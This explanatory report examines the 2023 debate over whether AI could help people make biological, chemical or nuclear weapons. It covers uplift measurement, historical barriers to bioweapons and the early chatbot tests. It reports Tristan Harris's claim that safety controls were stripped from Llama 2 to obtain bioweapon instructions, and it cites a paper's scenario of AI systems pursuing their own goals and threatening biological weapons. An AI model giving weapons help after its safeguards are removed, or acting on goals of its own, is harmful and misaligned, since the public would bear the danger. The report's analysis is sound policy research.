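# Could AI help design nuclear and biological weapons? The misuse argument in the 2023 debate over pausing AI

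## What was the fear, and what does making such a weapon require?

The misuse argument holds that powerful AI systems could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons that they could not have made alone, or help already capable groups make more harmful ones. Specialists group these weapons with radiological ones under the abbreviation CBRN. The argument reached a wide public in 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Nearly all the public evidence is about biology, because governments classify most of the important information about nuclear weapons.

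GPT-4 was then the newest language model from the American company OpenAI, which had released it earlier that month. A language model is an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions and carry out tasks in words, and a chatbot is a language model with a chat interface. GPT-4 was also a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and anyone with a paid ChatGPT subscription could use it. It could discuss laboratory work, though it wasn't built specially for biology, because the text used to train such models includes scientific papers and discussion forums.

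Biological design tools are a different sort of software, trained on biological data such as protein or genome sequences, that predicts how biological molecules will behave or proposes new ones. Jonas Sandbrink, then a doctoral researcher at Oxford, named them in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023). *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools, a wider class than design tools, from 76 countries. Almost as many came out in 2023 and 2024 as in the four years before. During the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers used protein models to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The same abilities could help someone make a weapon, which is what people in the field mean by dual use.

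### What counts as help

AI could help a would-be weapon maker in several ways, some of which a search engine already provides. The simplest is finding published information. AI could also teach. Sandbrink pointed out that a search engine returns documents, while a language model can combine many sources, explain them at a beginner's level and bring up factors the beginner did not know to ask about. AI could help plan what has to happen, in what order and with what resources, and help work out why an experiment failed. Help with design would come mainly from biological design tools. AI systems could also automate part of the work by directing other software or laboratory robots. Sandbrink expected automation only in the longer term but took it seriously, because a small group with automated help would have fewer people to coordinate in secret.

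A model's answer to a dangerous question makes an attack more likely only if several other conditions are met. The answer must be correct, and the person asking must be able to tell, since language models also produce confident falsehoods, known as hallucinations. The same information must be harder to get from a library or search engine. The person must also want to carry out an attack, have the skill and equipment to act on the answer, and have been held back by a lack of knowledge.

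*Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023) counts a model's capabilities as dangerous only if access to them significantly increases the risk of harm compared with what people could do without the model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) calls this added risk "marginal risk". It surveyed research on several kinds of misuse, including biosecurity threats, and found that most studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk.

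The more common word is uplift, meaning how much better someone does a task with an AI system than with the means they would otherwise have. Those other means, usually an internet search without AI, are the baseline. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) measures uplift by dividing the performance of people with the AI by the performance of people without it. If 4 people in 100 finish a task using the internet and 12 in 100 finish it using the internet and a chatbot, the uplift ratio is 3. The ratio doesn't show how likely success is, because a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000 also gives 3. When nobody in the comparison group succeeds, the ratio is undefined, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the system has given people an ability they lacked altogether. But the people in a small comparison group can all fail by chance. If twenty people each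 have a 5% chance of success, all twenty will fail more than a third of the time.

Red-teaming, the most familiar kind of safety test, also does not measure uplift. In red-teaming, people try to get harmful results out of a system. Vaccaro and colleagues observe that these exercises tend to end once the harmful text appears, and that the reports rarely compare it with what a motivated person could do using a web search. A red-team result can show that a model's safeguards fail, but to find out whether the failure matters, researchers need to compare people attempting a task with and without the model. Vaccaro and colleagues would add a third condition in which the model works alone, to see whether the person contributes anything. Nobody can ethically run such a trial on a real weapon, so participants do a harmless stand-in task. In every study of this type, it is an open question how well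 results on the stand-in predict results on the real task.

Choosing the baseline is difficult. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, notes that search engines now have AI built in, and that participants in the comparison group can go home and consult a chatbot in the evening. Either way, the comparison group gets some of the help being tested, so the measured uplift will probably be too small. Comparing each new model with the models already on the market creates a different problem. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of a slippery slope, since a developer can call each slightly more dangerous model acceptable compared with existing ones. If every model gave 10% more help than the one before, no single release would look alarming, but after ten releases the help would be about 2.6 times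 as great.

Two reports of "uplift" may describe different measurements, because organisations use the word in different senses. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that the research organisation RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI, while the British government's AI safety institute ties it to harmful tasks by bad actors. OpenAI rarely used the term, and then only for a change in performance from one version of a model to the next, with no human participants.

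### More people, or worse weapons

Sandbrink's main contribution was to separate two fears that people tended to conflate. One is that AI enables more people to cause harm, and the other is that it increases the worst harm anyone could cause. Language models mostly contribute to the first, because they could bring existing knowledge and methods to people who lack training. Biological design tools mostly contribute to the second, because they could let skilled groups make things that neither nature nor earlier programmes had produced.

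Sandbrink set this out in a two-by-two table of language models and design tools. With neither technology, most individuals cannot get hold of biological agents, and only a small number of actors could do large-scale harm. Language models alone would give more people today's capabilities. Design tools alone would leave the number of capable actors roughly unchanged but raise the limit of what those few could do. The worst case is having both, which would raise that limit and let more people reach it. Sandbrink thought the two technologies might well converge, for instance if a language model let an untrained person operate a design tool in plain English, or if language models trained further on biological data became the best design tools.

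Experts still spoke of lowering barriers and raising the ceiling in June 2025, when the Federation of American Scientists, an American policy organisation, brought together more than 50 of them (*Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks*, 2026). They disagree over which of the two deserves more worry. For *Revolution or Evolution?* (2025), Bajema and Zarka spent a year surveying and interviewing specialists in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, who expected states with money, data and trained staff to gain the most. These specialists were less worried about novices using chatbots. Many said that someone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably couldn't act on the answers. Several participants at the Federation's meeting were more concerned, and thought general-purpose models might already be making planning and troubleshooting easier for a wider range of users.

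Both are records of informed opinion, not measurements. Sandbrink acknowledged the same limit in 2023, when he called the risks in the article "largely speculative" and asked for controlled studies comparing AI with the internet.

### Why such weapons have been rare

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which takes a large industrial effort to produce. Much of the equipment needed for a biological weapon, by contrast, is used every day in medicine and agriculture, and the information has become easier to find over the past three decades. Yet Bajema and Zarka note that there are few documented cases of biological weapons programmes. Controls on dangerous materials partly explain this, but historians of the old programmes put more weight on knowledge and organisation.

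The fullest account is by the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who interviewed veterans of the American and Soviet programmes and spent two years on field research in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union had run part of its programme. Her *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012) argued that having the right information and the right experts does not guarantee a weapon. Success also depends on how managers organise the work, whether teams can talk to each other, and whether the programme is stable enough for people to learn from their failures. Secrecy damages all of this, because a covert programme picks people for loyalty over skill, keeps them apart, and cannot ask outsiders for advice. Her 2014 book of the same title applied the argument to the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes and to that of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo.

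Tacit knowledge, skill that people gain by practice and find hard to put into words, is central to making such a weapon. A published method leaves out much of what the researchers did, often because they did not notice doing it. Philip Egert's review in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) retells the book's leading example, a much-disputed virus experiment that took ten years to prepare and four to carry out, and was described in an eight-page article. Tacit knowledge can also be lost. In the early 2000s, the United States had trouble reproducing a material for its own missile warheads because specialists had retired.

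Sandbrink divided tacit knowledge into kinds and considered how far a chatbot could replace each. The muscle memory of handling laboratory tools would stay mostly out of reach until robots did the handling. But a language model might supply small unrecorded adjustments to a method, and the knowledge that arises when people from several specialities work together, because people could put both into words. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is more doubtful. In a podcast that George Mason University (2024) summarised, she said that AI does not remove the barrier, since new tools bring new problems and solving those takes new expertise. Both accept that manual skills take practice, but they disagree about how much of the remaining knowledge can be put into words. The historical cases cannot settle this, because no past programme had an adviser it could consult at any time.

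Her reviewers in the roundtable admired the book but found gaps in it. Alexander Montgomery, another political scientist, pointed out that the Soviet programme was so badly run that its disappointing results with genetic engineering are little guide to what the technique could do in better hands. One could say the same of AI. Jacques Hymans objected that the book never defines success. He argued that a programme can fall short of what an army wants and still be very dangerous, and that an accidental release from a Soviet facility in 1979 might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had blown the other way. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that an agent is not yet a weapon, and that by "effective working weapon" she meant one able to cause mass casualties when delivered. By that definition, the American and Soviet programmes succeeded and the other three failed. She did not claim the barriers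 would hold for everyone, writing that "what is unachievable in one context may be achievable in another".

Both sides cite the cult Aum Shinrikyo. Bleek, in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*, calls its 1990s programme the most extensive non-state biological weapons effort yet discovered. The cult had money, committed staff and strong motivation, but the programme failed. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, attributes the failure partly to the cult's paranoid and sometimes violent atmosphere, which left little room for sound scientific judgement. The cult's chemical programme got further, and in 1995 members released a nerve agent in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 6,000.

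*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) reconstructed both programmes with the help of insiders. *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011) reprinted the general lessons from the study's first edition, and several of them closely fit Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account. A small leadership group did the key work itself, which protected the secret but cut the programme off from people with the skills it needed. The hierarchy could start and fund projects quickly, but it gave control to people with poor judgement about the science. When presenting the study, Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, described tacit knowledge without using the term. He said that a biologist needs a "hands-on feel" for the work, while a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

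Aum's failure seems to support the sceptics, but Sandbrink drew the opposite lesson from it. The cult's chief biologist apparently missed a basic scientific distinction, and he also could not get a procedure to work although he had written instructions. A patient adviser might have helped with both problems. Sandbrink granted that Aum also failed for other reasons, and a chatbot would not have fixed the problems with its leadership. Danzig and colleagues warned that Aum kept going through accidents and repeated failures, and that a failed attempt may be an early sign of a later success.

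Making such a weapon also requires intent. Bajema and Zarka complain that writing about AI and weapons focuses on what people could do and neglects whether they would choose to do it. Few non-state groups have ever moved from interest in biological weapons to action. The groups most willing to kill usually have simpler means, and they tend to stay with methods they know. States have hesitated too. According to Sandbrink, the United States never included its 1960s biological weapons in its war plans, partly because it feared harming its own troops. But technology can change intent, and Sandbrink argued that governments might find biological weapons more attractive if design tools made them more predictable.

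### What one improved stage is worth

Bajema and Zarka divide a weapons programme into five stages, running from research to delivery, and argue that a group has to master all of them. This requirement can make success much less likely. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a group has a 50% chance of getting through each stage, and success at one doesn't affect its chances at the next. Its chance of getting through all five is 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 3%.

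If an AI system raises the chance of success at one stage from 50% to 90%, the overall chance becomes 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or just under 6%. Even perfect help at that stage could only double the original figure. Moderate help at every stage would make a bigger difference, because raising all five to 70% would bring the overall chance to about 17%, more than five times the original figure.

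It also matters which stage gets the help. Multiplying the chance of success at any one stage multiplies the overall chance by the same factor, so the weakest stage has the most room for improvement. Raising a stage from 10% to 50% makes the whole project five times as likely to succeed, while raising one from 90% to 100% makes it only about 11% more likely. If some stage stays near zero, help with the others barely changes the overall chance. Showing that a chatbot explains one stage very well therefore establishes little about the overall danger without also showing that this stage was the obstacle.

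This arithmetic simplifies real projects, partly because real groups retry failed stages. A group that can attempt each 50% stage up to three times has an 87.5% chance of passing any given stage and about a 51% chance of passing all five, compared with 3% without retries. But retries take time and money, and they give the police more chances to intervene. Japanese police were remarkably lax about Aum, but Danzig and colleagues found that even occasional or merely expected enforcement badly disrupted its weapons work.

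Success at one stage is also linked to success at the others, because how well a group is run tends to affect most of what it does. Suppose half of all groups have a 90% chance at every stage and the other half have 10%. The average at each stage is still 50%, but the average chance of finishing is now about 30%, and almost all of that comes from the competent half. Multiplying average chances can badly understate the danger from the best groups while overstating it for everyone else.

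The calculation also leaves out the number of people who try. If ten separate groups each have a 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 26%. With a hundred groups, it is about 95%. Sandbrink worried that AI assistants could increase the number of attempts simply by making the work look achievable, whether or not they made it so. Prominent warnings might do the same. Egert's review in the 2016 roundtable by Eden and colleagues repeats a remark by Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, that his organisation had become interested in biological weapons because its enemies kept saying how easy the weapons were to make.

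## Who brought weapons into the 2023 pause debate, and what did they say?

The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, does not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Its case for a pause rests on four questions, about propaganda, the automation of jobs, the creation of nonhuman minds that might replace people, and the loss of control of civilisation. The institute wanted AI labs to pause publicly and verifiably, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't do so quickly. During the pause, labs and outside experts were to write shared safety rules. By 5 May, the letter had 27,565 signatures.

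The letter comes closest to the subject in a footnote, which lists human cloning, changes to the human germline, eugenics and gain-of-function research as things that society had paused before. Gain-of-function research consists of experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger abilities. The institute cited it as a precedent for stopping, and did not suggest that AI would help anyone do such experiments. The word "nuclear" does not appear in the letter, although one of the signers was Rachel Bronson, president of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which has covered nuclear weapons since 1945.

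Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who had won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, advised the institute's staff on the text and signed it. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he gave disinformation and the concentration of power as reasons to slow down, and added that "humans with bad intentions" could do great damage with these tools in the coming years. That warning could include people using AI to make weapons, but his only military example was the autonomous drone, where the AI system is part of the weapon.

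The pause campaign first raised weapons nine days after the letter, in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The institute replied to readers who thought talk of human-level AI was hype that malicious people could misuse AI whatever it was called. Its first example was from 2022, when researchers showed that a model meant to propose drugs could propose toxic agents instead. The model did this on a computer, and nobody made a weapon. The institute also listed "weaponization" among the harms from AI of any ability, alongside effects on jobs and damage to the environment. It included a disclaimer that the answers do not necessarily reflect the views of the letter's signatories.

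The drug example was also weak support for the proposed pause. The institute wanted to stop only the largest training runs, which it said concerned "a very small pool of actors". The drug model was a specialised tool that already existed in 2022, so a pause on successors to GPT-4 would not have affected it. The example was decent evidence that someone could use an AI system to cause harm, but not that stopping larger language models would prevent that harm.

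The Future of Life Institute made its most direct claim on 12 April in *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a brief for governments. It warned that advanced AI could threaten national security, for example by making it cheap for non-state groups to develop chemical, biological and cyber weapons. Nuclear weapons are not on the list, and the institute gave no reason, though the difficulty of getting fissile material is an obvious one.

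This warning takes up one sentence of a 14-page document, and the institute cited nothing to support it, though a later footnote refers readers to the pages on weaponisation in OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4. Two of the recommendations also concern weapons. Under the first, independent auditors would check powerful general-purpose systems for "possible weaponization" before release. Under the second, a national AI agency, based on a plan by the economist Anton Korinek, would have auditors examine whether biomedical AI systems could create new pathogens. Governments could do both without a pause. The institute saw the pause as a way to "hold the moving target still" while governments got started, and admitted that six months might not be enough.

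### May: one sentence about extinction

On 30 May, another American nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published a 22-word statement calling for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be made a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of three leading AI companies as signers: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bengio also signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with him and had just left Google to speak more freely. No leader of Meta, the owner of Facebook, had signed.

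The May statement lists AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, though a quick reader could take it to mean that AI might cause them. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported that the vagueness was deliberate. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, wanted a text that experts could sign while disagreeing about the particular dangers and what to do about them, and he thought a long list of proposals would dilute the message. So a signature on the statement is no evidence that the signer worried about weapons or wanted a pause.

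Hendrycks was more specific in an email to a journalist, quoted in CBS News' *AI could pose "risk of extinction" akin to nuclear war and pandemics*. The first danger he listed was that malicious people could use AI "to design novel bioweapons more lethal than natural pandemics". He then listed the possibility that people might release a hostile AI on purpose, and a slow loss of control as economies came to depend on AI. The quoted part of the email gives no evidence for the bioweapons claim and no date by which it might come true. In the press release of the same day, he grouped the dangers differently, placing malicious use among the "immediate" risks and linking the threat to human existence to future systems.

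In its April brief, the institute had feared that more groups would be able to make weapons, while Hendrycks feared weapons worse than anything in nature. Sandbrink describes both dangers, and the second comes mainly from biological design tools. Pausing the training of larger language models would do little to prevent the danger Hendrycks described unless those models converged with biological design tools. Nobody in the public exchange over the statement seems to have raised this point.

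The Future of Life Institute endorsed the statement within hours. In *FLI on “A Statement on AI Risk” and Next Steps* (2023), it complained that two months had passed with "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown", and again asked for a pause on systems well beyond the state of the art. It also asked governments to prohibit open publication of the most powerful systems unless strict safety conditions were met, comparing this with existing limits on publishing dual-use research in biology and nuclear science. The institute did not repeat April's warning about cheap weapons.

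Some critics rejected the whole subject. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, asked why companies kept releasing a technology that frightened them, and said that if their fear was sincere, it might be time to "put the brakes on". She quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who said the talk of monsters distracted from what the companies were already doing, such as taking data and using vast amounts of energy. They were responding to the claim about extinction and didn't discuss whether a chatbot could help someone make a weapon.

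### September: Harris and Zuckerberg in the Senate

The claim about weapons received a direct reply on 13 September, when Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, brought more than 20 technology executives and advocates to the Capitol for a mostly closed meeting. The main source is a Washington Post report, carried by the Press Herald, which relies on two anonymous people for this part of its account.

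Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology and a well-known critic of social media, told the first AI Insight Forum in Washington that his team had quickly and cheaply removed the safety controls from Meta's language model Llama 2. He said the model had then given instructions for a biological weapon. Meta had released Llama 2 with open weights, meaning that anyone could download, run and modify it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, replied that anyone could find that information on the internet. Meta declined to comment afterwards. The Center for Humane Technology's *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington* confirmed that Harris had criticised the model in front of Zuckerberg.

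Zuckerberg's reply was about the baseline, meaning what people could already find online. To answer him, Harris would have needed to show that the instructions were correct and that a person could do more with them than with the online material. To support his reply, Zuckerberg would have needed to show that the online material was as complete and as easy to follow as the instructions. Neither man is reported to have made such a comparison.

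Zuckerberg did not mention weapons in the prepared remarks that Meta published. In *Mark Zuckerberg’s Remarks at AI Forum*, Zuckerberg (2023) argued that open release would let American companies set the technical standard for the world, make the software more secure through outside scrutiny, and give more people and businesses access. He also said that Meta could build safeguards into its models through the choice of training data, red-teaming and further training, while cloud companies added filters to the versions most people would use. Harris's test was aimed at the claim about safeguards, because a safeguard does little if the person who downloads the model can remove it. Zuckerberg said Meta would reconsider open release if systems came close to superintelligence. Altman set a lower threshold, telling reporters that open release was fine for some models but might not be for some future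 ones, and that developers would have to evaluate them as they went.

The pause that the March letter proposed would not have affected Llama 2, the model in this dispute, because it was less capable than GPT-4 and Meta had already released it. If Harris was right, the remedy was to control the release of model weights. Governments could do that without pausing training, and a pause would not guarantee that they did.

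Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, told the Guardian that month that developers must stop making more powerful models until the models could meet agreed safety standards, according to The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous AI pause letter*. He also called for strict control of open models, and compared sharing them to handing out blueprints for biological weapons. This was an analogy for how dangerous he thought it was to give such models away, and a looser claim than Harris's. One can accept it without believing that the models of 2023 contained usable blueprints.

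### October: a pause that depends on tests

Tegmark (2023) put his case to the senators on 24 October in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum*, submitted for a later session of the same forum. He divided AI into narrow systems, general-purpose systems that people can control, and systems so far beyond human ability that nobody could control them. He thought the first two kinds could supply nearly all the benefits. He saw the danger in the third kind, which he said the leading companies were openly trying to build, and he cited their executives on the possibility of mass casualties and even extinction.

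He did not name any weapon that AI might help someone make. He did ask that auditors assess the risk of publishing a model's weights before a developer could get a licence, since publication is "an irreversible act". But his defence of the pause letter, like the letter itself, was about losing control.

On the same day, 24 researchers published *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), a short consensus paper announced by CHAI (2023), Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley. It linked weapons and pausing more closely than any other source in this record. At least four of the 24, including Bengio and Russell, had signed the March letter. The paper called for regulators to examine advanced systems before release for dangerous capabilities, such as copying themselves without human help, breaking into computers, and "making pandemic pathogens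 widely accessible". It said governments must be prepared to license the development of exceptionally capable future systems and to "pause development in response to worrying capabilities" until adequate protections were ready. In the meantime, it said, companies should publish if-then commitments, which set out in advance what a company will do if it finds a particular capability in its system.

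The March letter had asked for an immediate pause of at least six months, regardless of what existing models could do. Bengio and colleagues instead asked for the power to stop when a worrying capability appeared. Under their proposal, a bad enough test result on biological weapons might lead to stronger safeguards or a halt. But they mentioned pathogens only in a passage about testing, and their example in the passage about pausing was models that could escape human control. They did not say how much help with pathogens would count as worrying, or whether that alone would justify a halt.

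The paper also says that AI systems pursuing goals of their own might use biological weapons, or threaten to, in an open conflict. This scenario doesn't involve a human terrorist asking an AI for help. Someone can therefore find it far-fetched and still take the misuse argument seriously, or doubt the misuse argument and still worry about this scenario.

### Three uses of the word "nuclear"

Writers in the debate often used nuclear language, and they did so for three purposes: to name a weapon that AI might help someone build, to convey the size of the danger by comparison, and to point to a model for regulation, including failures to learn from. The table sorts ten texts from 2023 by these uses and lists which weapons of mass destruction, if any, the writers thought AI might help people make.

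| Text | Weapons AI might help make | "Nuclear" as a weapon AI might help build | "Nuclear" as a comparison of size | "Nuclear" as a model or lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, pause letter | None | No | No | No |
| Future of Life Institute, FAQ | "Biochemical" | No | No | No |
| Future of Life Institute, policy brief | Chemical, biological | No | No | Yes |
| Bengio, reasons for signing | None | No | No | Yes |
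| May statement | None | No | Yes | No |
| Center for AI Safety, press release | None | No | Yes | Yes |
| Future of Life Institute, response to the statement | None | No | Yes | Yes |
| Javorsky, opinion article | None | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tegmark, October statement | None | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bengio and colleagues, October paper | Pandemic pathogens | No | No | Yes |

Eight of the ten texts contain the word. Five use it to convey the size of the danger, seven use it to offer a model or lesson, and four do both. None uses it for a weapon that AI might help build. People who wanted AI slowed or regulated wrote these texts, which are a small part of what people said that year. Still, if fear of AI-designed nuclear weapons had been driving the call for a pause, it ought to appear in them.

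Most comparisons between the size of the risk from AI and that from nuclear weapons are short and meant to impress. The Center for AI Safety's press release headline placed the risk from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", and Hendrycks said that people needed to have the conversations that nuclear scientists had been having before the atomic bomb. The Future of Life Institute wrote that no technology since the dawn of the nuclear age had raised the risk of global catastrophe so much. These claims show how worried the writer is but don't describe how the catastrophe would happen, so evidence about chatbots and weapons can neither support nor refute them.

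People who used nuclear technology as a model made more definite proposals. Bengio argued that countries had regulated nuclear weapons after the Second World War and could reach a similar agreement on AI. The institute wanted treaties like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, and a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Roose reported that Altman and two OpenAI colleagues had suggested a similar agency a week before the May statement. In September, people leaving the Senate meeting described some consensus on the idea, so it appealed to people who agreed on little else.

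Others cited nuclear power as a warning of what an accident can do to an industry. Russell, quoted in the April brief, said Chernobyl had "decimated the global nuclear industry" and that he did not want the same for his own field. Tegmark told the senators that after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the United States authorised no new nuclear plants for over 30 years. Both were trying to persuade people who liked AI that safety rules would protect it.

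Javorsky, a physician who worked for the Future of Life Institute, argued in *Treat AI Like a Biological Weapon, Not a Nuclear One* that the nuclear arms race had put speed ahead of safety and that the treaty banning biological weapons was the better example. Javorsky called that treaty a "pause" on an arms race and said it gave biotechnology room to develop responsibly. The article supports a pause on AI but does not claim that AI could help anyone make a biological weapon.

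### Wanting a pause and warning of weapons

Amodei is the clearest example of someone who warned about weapons without supporting a pause. *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI* records him saying in July that AI could let many more people misuse biology. Yet he, Altman and Hassabis had all refused to sign the pause letter, according to a book quoted in *WilliamKiely's Shortform* on the internet forum LessWrong. Hassabis told the book's author that a six-month moratorium would not help, because it would bind only those who signed. All three signed the May statement, which did not ask them to stop anything. Altman still favoured regulation, in the form of government licences for the largest models.

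The Future of Life Institute campaigned for a pause all year, but weapons were a small part of its case, limited to one example in the FAQ, one sentence in the brief and scattered calls for testing. Harris had signed the pause letter and made the most concrete claim about weapons of anyone discussed here, but he used it in an argument over whether to release models openly. Hendrycks named bioweapons first among his examples, but his organisation's statement proposed no measures. Zuckerberg dismissed Harris's claim and defended releasing models openly, but promised to reconsider later.

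The people most worried about weapons did not unite in favour of a pause. A person could accept every warning about biology and still conclude that companies should continue training but test their models better, keep the weights private or apply for licences. Someone else could think the weapons claims were weak and want a pause anyway, because they feared losing control of the systems or wanted time to write laws. When the Future of Life Institute launched a larger campaign in late 2025, its demand again centred on control and did not mention weapons. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reports more than 50,000 signatures for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to last until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it.

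## What did the chatbot demonstrations of 2023 show?

Harris's test of Llama 2 was one of several demonstrations in 2023 in which people asked a chatbot for help with a weapon and reported the answers. Politicians, journalists and policy researchers later cited published accounts of three others. The results show what evidence people had in 2023 when they argued about AI and weapons. They don't show what a language model can do in 2026, because newer models have long since surpassed all those involved, including GPT-4.

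### OpenAI's tests of GPT-4

The first account was OpenAI's own, in the *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety report published with GPT-4 in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute referred readers of its April brief to the report's short section on weapons. OpenAI had begun recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and eventually had more than 50, in fields from economics to cybersecurity, including some specialists in chemistry, biological risk or nuclear risk. The testers checked whether the model could supply information needed to develop, acquire or spread nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons. Much of what OpenAI reported concerns an early version with few safeguards, which showed the model's underlying abilities more clearly than the version it sold.

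The testers researched a set of questions using both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines. They finished faster with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours, without losing accuracy. OpenAI concluded that a main source of risk was the model's ability to produce "publicly accessible but difficult-to-find information" in a form that a non-expert could understand. The company expected the model to be most useful to individuals and non-state groups without scientific training.

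This comparison gave the tests a rough baseline, which the later demonstrations lacked. But OpenAI did not publish the questions, the times or how the testers divided the work, and Gaulkin (2023), in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do…*, reported that no one had rigorously compared speeds. If the same person researched a question twice, the second attempt would have been quicker whichever tool they used. The testers were also experts who could recognise a wrong answer and move on, while OpenAI's conclusion was about people who could not. Saving a few hours also matters little in a project that takes months or years, unless the person would otherwise have given up.

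OpenAI called access to GPT-4 "an insufficient condition for proliferation", because a weapon maker also needs laboratory equipment and materials that are often hard to get. Many of the model's answers were too vague to use, impractical, or wrong in ways that could delay or sabotage a project. Long answers were more likely to contain errors, and the model repeated popular misconceptions about radioactivity. The testers could not get it to design new biochemical substances. They did not try to estimate how likely anyone was to use the model to develop weapons. OpenAI acknowledged that most of its testers had ties to Western, English-speaking countries and had advanced degrees or industry experience, and that its way of finding them probably favoured risks that academics and AI firms already had in mind.

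The testers had different impressions of the model. Lauren Kahn, a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, spent about ten hours with it, mostly using a version without the safety measures, and told Gaulkin that she "didn't think it was that scary". But she had looked mainly at disinformation, hacking and tampering with military data, so her view is little evidence about biological risks. Murgia (2023) quoted another tester, who saw a "significant risk of people doing dangerous chemistry". Murgia wrote that the findings had allowed OpenAI to keep such results out of the public version, but OpenAI itself said only that it had reduced the risks and that many remained.

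John Burden, a Cambridge researcher who had signed the pause letter, had read the report but was not one of the testers. He doubted that GPT-4 would make anyone more likely to carry out an attack. The model could shorten the research, but he wasn't sure that research was the biggest obstacle. He worried more that somebody would release a version without the safety measures, in which case "all bets are off". He welcomed OpenAI's openness but warned that testing inside a company can create pressure to "shove things under the rug".

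### An hour in an MIT classroom

The best-known demonstration came three months later from Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had been warning about synthetic biology for years. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise from an MIT course on catastrophic risks from biology. Three groups of three or four people, none with graduate training in science, had one hour to find out whether chatbots could help a non-expert cause a pandemic. They could ask GPT-4 up to 25 questions, and they could also use its predecessor GPT-3.5, chatbots from Microsoft and Google, and several open models. Each group used the chatbots on one shared computer. The paper is based on what the groups reported at the end.

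The chatbots named pathogens that scientists had already discussed as pandemic threats and outlined how someone might try to obtain them. They seldom refused. Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make agents able to cause a pandemic widely accessible "as soon as they are credibly identified", even to people with little laboratory experience.

The authors judged that each pathogen the chatbots had suggested was either unlikely to start a pandemic or out of a non-scientist's reach. They wrote that chatbots "cannot yet" reliably guide a non-expert through causing a pandemic, and attributed this mainly to the lack of publicly known agents that would do it, more than to any weakness in the chatbots. Their conclusion was therefore a forecast that depended on scientists first identifying such an agent.

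The exercise had no comparison group without chatbots. A fourth group with only a search engine might have found the same material in the same hour, or almost none of it, so the exercise couldn't show whether the chatbots made a difference. The students could also use search engines on their own devices, which makes it harder to tell how much of what they found came from the chatbots. They weren't typical novices either, because experts had already spoken to them about deliberate pandemics, which would have given them a better idea of what to ask.

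Nobody outside the project checked whether the answers would work. Soice and colleagues judged that the main suggestions matched what an expert would have said, but noticed that in one case the chatbots had left out an essential requirement. A non-expert might well have missed the omission. Nobody tested the answers in a laboratory, even with a harmless substitute, and the students ran out of time before asking a chatbot to take them through a procedure. The exercise therefore didn't test whether the students had the skill to carry out the work, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and other sceptics considered the most important obstacle.

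Soice and colleagues conceded much of this. They called the exercise "qualitative" and said it was not a rigorous, pre-registered experiment with detailed records, but they published it because they found the results worrying enough to need a response. They recommended three measures, none of which requires anyone to stop training larger models. They wanted outside experts to test any model larger than GPT-3 before public release, developers to remove the most dangerous publications from training data, and companies that make DNA to screen every order. By their preliminary estimate, the publications to be removed made up less than 1% of the papers in PubMed, a large index of biomedical research.

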